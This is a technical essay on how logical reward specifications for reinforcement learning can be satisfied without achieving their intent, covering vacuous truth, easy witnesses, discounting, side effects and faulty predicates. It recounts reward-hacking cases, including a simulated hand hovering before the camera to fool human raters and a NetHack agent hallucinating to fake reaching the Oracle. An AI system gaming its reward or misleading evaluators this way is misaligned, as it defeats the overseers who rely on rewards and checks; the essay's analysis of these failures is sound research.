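- not_all_p_hold(T) is true if some object with property p has not yet appeared in the observations made in the current machine state, up to step T;
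- all_p_hold(T) is true if the program cannot derive not_all_p_hold(T);
- a_pred(p, T), the condition on the edge, is true if all_p_hold is true at step T but not at step T − 1.

If no object has the property, the first rule never applies, so all_p_hold is true at every step. The condition on the edge is then true at step 0, which has no step before it, and false at every later step. In the task of visiting all yellow checkpoints and then the goal, this edge leaves the start state, so on a grid without yellow checkpoints the machine would move on at once and the agent would only have to walk to the goal. In the task that begins with a blue checkpoint, the machine reaches the "all yellow" edge after step 0, so the edge never fires and the agent cannot earn any reward.

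The written definition in the same paper gives a different answer. Under that definition, "for all" holds when every instance is in the buffer. If the instances are the objects listed under that colour, as in the paper's examples, then with no instances "for all" holds immediately in both tasks. No agent could exploit this gap on these grids, because it cannot remove a checkpoint. But a designer could run into it by accident when moving a machine to a new grid, which is one of FORM's main purposes.

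### Off, but not at the same time

FORM's buffer keeps past observations, so a robot can also make ∀X.off(X) ("all lights are off") count as true without ever having all the lights off at the same time. With two lights, it can do this in three steps.

| Step | Robot's action | Off now | In the buffer | ∀X.off(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches lamp 1 off | Lamp 1 | Lamp 1 | False |
| 2 | Switches lamp 1 on | None | Lamp 1 | False |
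| 3 | Switches lamp 2 off | Lamp 2 | Lamps 1 and 2 | True |

The reward machine gives the reward even though the house is never dark. A robot whose camera needs light to find the next switch would have a reason to keep the house lit.

The formula can be repaired in FORM's own language by writing ¬∃X.lit(X), "no lamp is lit". FORM evaluates "there exists" on the latest observation only, so this version holds only while all the lamps are off. "Every lamp is off" means something different in FORM, but the two wordings are equivalent in standard logic, so a person who learned logic from a textbook would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

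The repaired formula still needs to hold for only a moment. As soon as it does, the machine moves on and stops checking, so the robot can switch everything off for one step and then switch it all back on. If the machine checked only at the end of the night, the robot could leave the lamps on until just before dawn. Checking at every step from ten o'clock until morning would prevent both, but then the robot would lose its reward if anyone got up and turned on the bathroom light. That would give it a reason to block the switch, much as it had a reason to guard the cups.

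Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, defined two kinds of constraint that apply at different times. A "dont-disturb" constraint protects a condition at every step of a plan. A "restore" constraint applies only at the end, which suits an agent that must uncompress files to search them and should compress them again afterwards. Both protect only what was true when the agent received its command, so the agent does not have to clean up after others. The agent must refuse a command that it can carry out only by violating a dont-disturb constraint, but a command takes precedence over a restore constraint. Someone has to decide which kind each condition needs, and the wording of the condition does not show which is right. For example, "the front door is closed" could be a restore constraint in most homes, but it should be a dont-disturb constraint in a home with a cat that might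 escape.

### The easiest cup

A witness is an object that makes a "there exists" statement true. If the owner wants coffee but the reward is for ∃x (cup(x) ∧ clean(x)), "some cup is clean", then a clean cup already at the back of the cupboard is a witness, and the robot gets its reward for doing nothing. If every cup is dirty, the robot will wash whichever one takes the least effort, even if it is too small for coffee. The delivery policy that stopped after bringing one box to Paris also relied on a witness that took little effort to produce.

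The author often wants this freedom. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a software agent that accepts goals in first-order logic. Asked to print a file on any free printer in the building, it looks up the list of printers and checks each one until it finds one that is free. The user doesn't have to say which printer to use, but may have to climb four floors to collect the page. The agent could also take goals that named a particular machine, or goals that allowed any machine within limits, such as a computer-science machine at the University of Washington. Etzioni and Weld found that goals with limits struck a useful balance. They wanted to avoid both endless questions and enormous searches, but limits also rule out some witnesses that take little effort to find.

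For the coffee, the limit could be a place:

∃x (cup(x) ∧ clean(x) ∧ on(x, table1)).

The cup in the cupboard no longer counts. But if a guest is drinking tea at the table, the quickest solution may be to pour out the tea, rinse the cup and put it back. More conditions can exclude cups that are in use or too small, but each one removes only the witnesses that somebody thought of. Ardon and colleagues exclude a witness by name in their task of visiting any green checkpoint except number 12. That works on one grid, but it ties the formula to that grid's numbering.

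Replacing "some" with "every" means the agent can no longer choose which cup satisfies the formula. But ∀x (cup(x) → clean(x)) is vacuously true when there are no cups, and the agent can satisfy it by smashing any dirty cups, which is quicker than washing them.

Easy witnesses can also go unnoticed inside a longer formula. "Every cup is on a shelf" contains "there exists a shelf", so the robot may crowd all fifty cups onto the lowest one. Reserving a different shelf for each cup would prevent this but would require fifty shelves.

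### Everything else in the kitchen

The formula about cups contains no condition on vases, letters or pets. A kitchen with shelved cups earns the same reward whether the vase is broken or intact. Dharna and colleagues illustrate reinforcement learning with a robot that puts away a mug and loses reward if it breaks the mug. Someone had to think of that penalty, and a formula about where mugs are would not contain it.

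Planning researchers have long dealt with a related difficulty, the frame problem. When they describe an action in logic, they must also account for everything the action does not change. Picking up a cup leaves the walls the same colour and the other cups where they were, and it would be tedious to write such facts down for every action. The usual solution is the STRIPS assumption, named after an early planning system, that anything an action's description does not mention stays the same.

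Under the STRIPS assumption, anything an action's description does not mention stays the same, but anything a goal does not mention may change. A planner can therefore predict whether the robot's route will break a vase, but a goal that does not mention the vase does not make the planner prefer a route that leaves it intact.

Weld and Etzioni's example is an agent that must bring disk use below 90%, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. As Etzioni and Weld note, it is no help that the planner is sound, meaning that its plans are guaranteed to reach the goal. Deleting the files does reach the goal. Their remedy was a dont-disturb constraint on the formula

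written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file).

The constraint is that every file must either be on tape or still exist. Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with this constraint. If deleting a file would violate it, the planner can first add a step that backs up the file, or it can look for another way to free up space. If neither is possible, it refuses the command. Etzioni and Weld had not yet implemented these ideas when they described the agent.

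A similar addition repairs the formula about cups:

∀x (cup(x) → ∃y (shelf(y) ∧ on(x,y))) ∧ ∀x (intact₀(x) → intact(x)).

A dont-disturb constraint requires everything that was intact this morning to be intact now. This protects the vase and the cups, but it does not stop the robot from spilling tea on the letters unless a wet letter counts as damaged. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022) by Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues uses a similar but stricter constraint, a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. Their algorithm learns during its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, and in a large experiment it often did better than just discarding forbidden states. But if the condition is "some vase is broken" and one is already broken at the start, no plan is acceptable, whereas a dont-disturb constraint would allow the existing damage but forbid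 more.

All these repairs protect only what somebody has listed. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, develops the alternative, a general preference for leaving things alone. The simplest version looks for a plan that reaches the goal while changing as few other facts as possible. But facts are not equally important. Moving a spoon from the drawer to the table changes two atoms, because on(spoon, drawer) becomes false and on(spoon, table) becomes true. Breaking a vase may change just one, so a robot that minimizes the number of changed atoms would break the vase rather than move the spoon.

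Klassen and colleagues therefore also tried counting the goals that a plan puts out of other agents' reach. Their method needs a list of goals that others might have, each with a weight. It turns the original problem into a larger planning problem with costs:

1. The planner finds actions that reach the robot's own goal, then stores a copy of the resulting state.
2. Starting from that copy, it tries to reach one of the listed goals using only the actions of the agent who might want it.
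3. If it succeeds, it can tick off that goal for free. Otherwise it must pay the goal's weight.
4. It restores the copy and repeats the test for the next goal.

The cheapest complete plan begins with the actions that leave the most goals within reach, allowing for their weights.

In one test, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil wherever it drives, and animals cannot cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells. The table shows this problem and one from a floor-painting domain, with all weights set to 1.

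| Problem | What the planner minimized | Other facts changed | Others' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Neither | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Truck | Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Truck | Goals blocked | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |
| Floor | Neither | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Floor | Facts changed | 2 | 1 | 16.9 s |
| Floor | Goals blocked | Not reported | 0 | 56.4 s |

Counting the goals helped the animals, though it took 76 times as long as ordinary planning. Counting the changes did not help them, and on the floor problem it blocked a goal that the careless plan had left achievable. These are small, hand-made problems that Klassen and colleagues present as a proof of concept, but the floor problem is enough to show that a plan can make fewer changes and still do more harm.

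Unlike the earlier repairs, this one can't be checked from the list of true atoms alone. "No one else's goal has become unreachable" is a statement about what others could do next, so checking it also takes a planner and an accurate model of the world. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt goals that are not on the list. The method also considers only what others can do after the robot has finished, not what they are doing while it works.

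None of these methods can protect something that the vocabulary has no word for. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise give this as one of six reasons why people write incomplete goals. Others are that people do not foresee the side effect, do not know which predicates are available, or expect the machine to have common sense. In the past, the same person often wrote both the goal and the model, and the model covered little beyond the task. Goals seemed complete because the model left out objects such as vases. A model learned from data might have a larger vocabulary, which would let a planner detect more side effects, but the person writing the goal would know less of that vocabulary.

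Some side effects are unintended changes to what people know or believe, which do not show up in the physical state. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith consider these in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022). For example, a robot that tidies cups onto a new shelf leaves their owner with a false belief about where the cups are.

### Can people see the faults?

A defender of logical rewards could accept all of this and reply that the faults are at least visible. The formula about cups fits on one line, and its loophole is obvious once someone mentions the hammer. A neural network trained to score tidy kitchens might have the same fault, but there would be no readable formula to reveal it.

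Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people find such faults unprompted. They showed 62 people short specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on numbers with operators for time. For each one, participants could answer that it was valid (every plan that met it would win the game), that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose. The last kind of fault is the one that matters for gaming, because it lets an agent satisfy the specification and still fail at the task.

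On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" could have expected to score about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering all the plans that the specification allowed.

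Each specification appeared as a raw formula, in indented English or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English but did not do significantly better with it. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and length had no significant effect within that range. The repaired formula that ties cups to the start of the day has 16 symbols, not counting brackets. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were just as confident when they were wrong.

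The experiment is evidence against the assumption that people will notice a fault because the text is short, but it is not conclusive for rewards. The game was new to the participants, most of them had no training in logic, and nobody was checking a formula they had written themselves for a place they knew well. The formulas were also about positions and times, not objects and quantifiers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found no tests of this claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

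The reply is also stronger for some faults than for others. Vacuous truth and easy witnesses follow from the form of the sentence, so a reader can look for them systematically by asking, for each "if", whether the agent could make the condition false and, for each "there exists", which object would be easiest to use. Software can automate part of this check. The timing loophole is harder to find, because ∀X.off(X) looks the same whether the program checks the lamps together or one at a time. Omitted conditions are harder still, because a sentence about cups doesn't mention the vase, and a reader has to think about the kitchen itself to notice that it is missing.

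## Loopholes in turning truth into numbers

Training can go wrong even when the formula means exactly what its author wanted and the labelling function makes no mistakes. The author wants the policy most likely to make the formula true, but training optimizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, which a different policy may maximize.

### Sooner or surer

A robot can carry the cups one at a time, which takes 20 steps and always works. It can also pile them on a tray, which takes 5 steps but breaks some of them half the time. The repaired formula ties the cups to the start of the day, so a broken cup makes success impossible. The reward is 1 when the formula becomes true, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Carrying the cups singly is then worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, while using the tray is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.30. Training therefore favours the tray, despite its lower chance of success.

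A higher discount factor would help. The careful method scores higher if γ¹⁵ is greater than 0.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.955. If that method took 200 steps, γ would have to be above 0.996. The designer has to choose γ without knowing how long the safe methods take or how often the fast ones fail. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no discounted reward and discount factor chosen in advance work for every set of probabilities, even when the task is just to reach a goal eventually.

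In the proof, the agent chooses once between a shortcut and a waiting room. At first, the shortcut always reaches the goal and the waiting room never leads there, so a faithful reward must give the shortcut a higher return, by some margin. The proof then adds a tiny probability that the shortcut fails, and a tiny probability at each step that the agent passes from the waiting room to the goal. Waiting is now better, because it is certain to succeed eventually. But the agent will probably still be waiting when discounting has made all further rewards negligible, so both returns are almost the same as before and the shortcut still has the higher one. The proof allows the reward to depend on the whole history, so a reward machine with more memory would not help.

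For a task with a fixed end, the simplest fix is not to discount. If the agent receives 1 at the end of the episode when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, its expected return equals the probability of success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this kind of reward and includes a theorem linking expected return to the probability of satisfaction.

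Alechina and Logan's teaching slides, *Lecture 2*, make a stronger claim for the same idea. Their "task completion" machines give a reward only when the task ends, for example 1 for success and −∞ for a violation. According to the slides, an optimal policy for such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if that is possible. This claim is too strong when the reward is discounted and outcomes are uncertain. A penalty of −∞ would rule out the tray if every failure broke a cup. But if the cup rolled under the fridge, out of the robot's reach, the task would never end, the reward would be 0, and the tray would again have the higher expected return. And if every policy had some small chance of breaking a cup, every expected return would be −∞, however careful the robot was.

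### Paying for each cup

Because end-of-task rewards are sparse, designers often add partial credit. If the robot earns one point each time a cup arrives on a shelf, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, shelving five cups earns at most 5 points. But the robot can earn about 1/(1 − 0.99²), or 50, by taking one cup off the shelf and putting it back every two steps, while the other four cups stay on the table.

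A reward machine that records which cups it has already rewarded prevents this, since five cups can earn at most five points. But like FORM's buffer, it still counts a cup that the robot shelves and then removes.

Another repair is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 and which Olivieri and colleagues list among the early remedies for sparse rewards. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, such as the number of cups on shelves. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

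F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same holds for an endless run with a bounded potential, because γᴺ shrinks to 0. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

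With this reward, the robot gains nothing by moving a cup back and forth. Taking the only shelved cup off gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. Putting it back gives 0.99, or 0.9801 after one step of discounting, so the total is −0.0199. Leaving the cup on the shelf for the same two steps gives −0.01 each time, which also totals −0.0199 after discounting.

Forgetting to set the final potential to 0 can undo the guarantee. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot earns 1 if all five cups end up on shelves. Policy A always shelves four cups and never the fifth. Policy B moves all five at once, which works half the time and otherwise leaves none on a shelf. The unshaped reward is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. If the potential at the end is still the number of shelved cups, A earns 4 and B earns 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3, which reverses the ranking. For owners who would prefer A, the original reward was wrong, and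 correct shaping would have preserved that mistake, just as it preserves the preference for the tray.

Alechina and Logan describe a way to derive the potential from the reward machine itself, by treating the machine as a small decision process and using the value of each machine state as its potential. In the coffee task, with γ = 0.9 and each edge counted as one step, the potential is 0.9 at the start, 1 once the robot has coffee, and 0 after it steps on a decoration. Stepping on a decoration at the start immediately reduces the robot's reward by 0.9, and each step of delay reduces it by 0.09, so the robot gets feedback long before it delivers any coffee.

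### Tasks without an end

Some formulas describe behaviour that should continue forever, such as "visit the charger again and again, and never enter the nursery". An automaton for such a formula has accepting transitions, and a run satisfies the formula if it takes them infinitely often. Giving the agent a point for each accepting transition rewards it for taking them more often, which the formula does not require.

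*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two policies. The first always takes an accepting transition every ten steps, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns 0.1 points per step. The second takes an accepting transition at every step in half of its runs and never takes one in the other half. It satisfies the formula only half the time but earns an average of 0.5 points per step. Raising the discount factor does not make the first policy score higher than the second, because the second also has the higher long-run average.

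They found another error in an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), which used Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton can offer several ways to satisfy a formula, each with its own good and bad transitions. The method made a separate reward function for each way that rewarded good transitions and penalized bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy was certain to satisfy the formula, at least one of these reward functions would lead to such a policy, given a high enough penalty and discount factor.

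The counterexample is a square of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are good, and the opposite corner is bad. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is, while "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The task is to settle in either good cell forever without entering the bad one. Going once and then resting always works. But each reward function gives reward in only one of the good cells. If the agent lands in the other, it gets more reward by leaving and trying again, which risks the bad corner. With p = 0.5, it succeeds only two-thirds of the time under either reward function.

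Hahn and colleagues use a different kind of automaton with a single set of accepting transitions. Each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the run ends this way. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to earn the reward, however rarely it takes them. A policy that takes only 20 earns it with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9 but only 0.02 for ζ = 0.999. For ζ above some threshold, the policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The researchers tested the method on 21 small models and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker, which calculates them from a full description of the environment. This measured success separately from the reward, but still against the same formula.

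The threshold for ζ depends on probabilities that the designer usually does not know, so *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these methods as using proxies that match the formula only in a limit that no actual setting reaches. The rewards also tend to arrive very late. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) address this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* with a shaped reward equivalent to a special form of discounting.

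### What training can guarantee

A faithful reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn a good policy in a known amount of time. The usual standard for such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For any tolerance ε and failure rate δ, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of training steps it needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

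*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula of linear temporal logic can meet this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The light is on now and at the next step" qualifies. "The robot eventually reaches the charger" does not, because a robot that has not arrived yet might still do so. "The robot never enters the nursery" does not either.

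The reason is easiest to see with a robot that has two buttons. One opens the way to the charger with probability p at each press, the other drops the robot into a pit with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. Until something happens, it can only guess, and the probability that anything happens in N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

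N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no fixed number is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on such an environment, the number of samples needed also grew as p fell.

Discounted rewards do meet the standard because rewards in the distant future hardly count, but for the same reason they misrepresent "eventually". A deadline avoids both problems. "Every cup is on a shelf at step 500" can be checked at step 500, and the agent can earn an undiscounted reward then. However, if the only check is at the deadline, the robot can leave everything until just before it, as with the lamps that stayed on until dawn. Without a deadline, a designer can still get a guarantee by assuming something about the environment, such as a minimum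 for its transition probabilities.

### More faithful translations

The distortion from discounting disappears if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward per step. For "eventually every cup is on a shelf", a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the formula first becomes true. A successful run then averages 1 and a failed run averages 0, so the expected average is the probability of success, which is 1 for carrying the cups one at a time and 0.5 for using the tray. Alur and colleagues proved that this approach works for reaching a goal and for avoiding a danger, but left open whether it could work for all of linear temporal logic.

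Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that such objectives can be faithfully translated into long-run average rewards, provided the reward has memory. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves home. A machine that tracks whether the car has made zero visits, one visit or more than one can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The general construction also remembers every transition the agent has seen, so the machine can become exponentially large. The construction requires an environment with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent.

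Le and colleagues learn from these rewards by solving a series of discounted problems, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with γ = 1 − 1/k. With probability 1, the policies are optimal from some k onwards, but the designer cannot know which k. A finite delay also doesn't change a long-run average, so a robot that shelves the cups next year earns as much as one that shelves them today.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to reset the environment between episodes. Its method applies to formulas whose truth does not depend on any finite initial stretch of behavior, such as "eventually the kitchen stays tidy forever". It can also maximize a second reward, such as low energy use, among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. In experiments, it reliably found optimal policies in some continuing tasks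 where earlier approaches failed. But the basic guarantee assumes that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, which is false in a kitchen where cups can break.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns to reach a goal without converting it into rewards. At each stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, runs enough simulations to estimate the environment under that assumption, and computes the policy most likely to reach the goal. With probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy. Avoiding rewards removes the discount factor and any distortion it causes, but the designer still cannot tell when the last suboptimal policy has passed.

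All three results take the formula and the labelling function as given, so they leave the formula's own loopholes open.

### Degrees of truth

A designer can also make rewards less sparse by replacing true and false with a score. Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Signal temporal logic gives each formula a robustness score, which is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. The size of the score is the margin by which the formula is true or false. If a cup must stand at least 5 cm from the edge of a shelf and stands 7 cm away, the score is 2. "And" takes the lowest of the scores it combines, and "or" takes the highest. "For all" and "always" work like long "ands", so they take the lowest score over all objects or all times.

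The table compares this rule with averaging, for a cup and a glass that must both stand at least 5 cm from the edge.

| Cup's margin (cm) | Glass's margin (cm) | Both far enough from the edge? | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | −1 | No | −1 | 4.5 |

If the reward averages the margins, a robot scores higher by placing the cup very safely and the glass too close to the edge than by giving both a margin of 2 cm. Using the lowest score instead avoids this, but it can leave progress unrewarded. When the glass has a margin of 1 cm, moving the cup from 2 cm to 10 cm doesn't raise the reward. With fifty cups, only the worst-placed one affects the score. If no cups are left, the lowest score over an empty list is infinite by mathematical convention, so smashing them all would give the highest possible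 score.

The choice of units can also change what the robot works on. If one condition limits the cup's distance from the edge and another limits its tilt, the rule compares centimetres with degrees. Switching from centimetres to metres can change which condition has the lowest score without changing whether the formula is true.

Fuzzy logic can compute "and" by taking the lowest degree of truth or by multiplying the degrees. Both methods agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1, but they can give different results for degrees in between. If each of fifty cups is "on a shelf" to degree 0.9, the lowest degree is 0.9 and the product is about 0.005. Multiplication also allows trade-offs. Lowering one cup's degree from 0.9 to 0.5 to raise another's from 0.5 to 1 increases their product from 0.45 to 0.5.

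Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, address some of these problems. They build tasks from formulas of signal temporal logic, arranged in a tree that specifies which parts come in sequence, which run in parallel and which are alternatives. The potential Φₜ is the robustness score of the run up to step t, and the main reward is

rₜ = α(γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

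where α sets the scale. This has the same form as potential-based shaping, but here the final potential is not 0. The sum therefore leaves the final score, αγᴺΦ_N, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state.

They add two more terms. The first is a shaping potential that adds up the scores of all the parallel parts, so that progress on any of them earns a reward. It is 0 at the end, so it does not affect the ranking of policies. The second is a penalty at every step on which the agent violates a safety condition. Without it, an agent that had already broken an "always" condition would have no reason to avoid breaking it again, because nothing it did later could restore the score.

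Even with these additions, the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to succeed. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. Suppose one policy achieves a margin of 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise just misses, while another always achieves a margin of 1. Ignoring discounting, their average scores are about 4.5 and 1. They prove that the probability of success is at least the average score, after safety penalties, divided by the highest possible score. If the highest possible score is 5, this guarantees a success probability of about 0.9 for the first policy but only 0.2 for the second, which never fails. When actions have no random effects and a positive score is possible from almost every starting state, every policy that maximizes the return satisfies the formula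 with probability 1.

A designer who cares only whether the formula is true could give a reward of 1 for satisfying it and use the robustness score only as a shaping potential, set to 0 at the end. The score would then guide the search without changing which policy is best. However, the robot would have no reason to leave a margin, so it might put a cup exactly 5 cm from the edge, where a small error in measuring the cup's position could change whether the formula is judged true.

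## Hand-written predicates and object lists

A labelling function has to determine from measurements whether on(cup1, shelf1) is true. Programmers often write the tests for this by hand. For "on", they might require the base of the cup to be less than 1 cm above the shelf and its centre to be within the shelf's edges. A cup standing on the shelf passes, but so does a cup that the robot holds just above the shelf and then takes away. Even if the formula is correct, an agent can game it in any state where it is true according to the tests but false as its author understood the words.

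### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one. One version of their reward used three hand-written predicates:

- "Reach" is true if the point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the red brick.
- "Grasp" is true if the red brick is more than 3 cm above the table.
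- "Stack" is true if the centre of the red brick is inside a small box around the place where it would sit on the blue brick.

At each step, the agent received 1 if "stack" was true, otherwise 0.25 if "grasp" was true, and otherwise 0.125 if "reach" was true.

Popov and colleagues meant "grasp" to describe a relation between the hand and the brick, but their test measured only the brick's height. They assumed the brick could be high enough to pass only if the arm was holding it. While they were designing the reward, the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick.

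*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The description reads as if a higher face earned more reward, and a reader asked why the agent had not put the brick upside down on the blue one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna explained in a comment on *Specification gaming* that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. Flipping the brick on the table was the easiest way to get it.

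Measuring the height of the brick's centre would stop this exploit, since turning the brick upside down hardly changes that height. But if the brick were more than 6 cm long, the agent could stand it on end and lift the centre above 3 cm. Krakovna and colleagues propose a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue brick. A red brick alone on the table cannot meet this description, whichever way up it is.

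The reward already included a relation between the two bricks, but the agent earned nothing from it by flipping the brick. Popov and colleagues could not reward only "stack", because an agent that started with both bricks on the table never learned the task that way. They added "grasp" to give partial credit, which created the loophole. They later did without "grasp" by starting each episode at a random point in a run of a controller that could already stack. Every agent trained this way learned the task from "stack" alone within a million steps.

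Even the test for "stack" can pass when the red brick is not stacked on the blue one. Because the blue brick can move, the test measures the red brick's position relative to it. If the blue brick has fallen on its side, a red brick lying next to its top face passes. A red brick that the hand is still holding in place also passes. Popov and colleagues report neither exploit, but both follow from their formula. They suggest that a real robot could use a contact sensor on the blue brick instead, though a simple one would also respond to a fingertip.

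### When the test depends on appearances

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball without writing a reward. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The clips showed the scene from only one angle, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Christiano's team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

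The people in this experiment acted as the labelling function for the relation holding(hand, ball). A program with access to the simulator could have checked the fingers' positions and their contact with the ball, and a reward based on that check would have prevented the trick. A robot in a real kitchen has only its sensors. If it tests for "holding" by checking whether the hand overlaps the ball in a camera image, the trick works again, even though the formula is the same.

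A more elaborate case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which simple text symbols represent the characters. One task in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent 1,000 points for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. As a formula, the goal is

∃x (oracle(x) ∧ near(agent, x)).

*Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) combined this reward with a second one derived from a language model's preferences among the game's messages. The agent completed the task in 40% of its games, according to Dharna and colleagues, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It then killed and ate the mold and stayed near another monster without attacking it. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters, and eventually this monster looked like the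 Oracle. The program then marked the task complete, because it checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle.

Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover this exploit. An agent whose second reward came from a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning also missed it, and went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The goal and its test were the same in all three cases. A faulty test can therefore go unnoticed until an agent has the skills to exploit it, and the absence of observed gaming is weak evidence that a predicate is sound.

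Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version in which success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. This repair adds a condition to the formula to make up for a bad predicate. It was possible only because someone had found out when appearances are misleading. A test that used the game's own record of which character is the Oracle would not depend on appearances, but there is no such record for the cups in a kitchen.

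Sometimes a designer chooses the wrong one of two similar predicates because both look reasonable as formulas. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining items, which a program detected by checking the inventory. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that the agent exploited. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. The item is unusable, so the agent collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table on which to make a pickaxe. The game does not count this as crafting, so a reward for crafted(agent, table) based on crafting events would have prevented the exploit, while a reward for has(agent, table) based on the inventory would not.

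### Which exploits a formula would have prevented

The racing boat that circled to collect power-ups is an easier case, because a reward for finishing the race would have given it nothing for circling. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from StarCraft II, a battle game in which some units have shields that regenerate. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemies, and the agents learned to leave shielded enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again. A reward for "every enemy is defeated" would have removed the reason to wait.

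But in another experiment on the same game, without rewards for partial progress, the agents found a different exploit. They left the area where the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. This still made "every enemy is defeated" true, so the designers had to change how the boundary worked.

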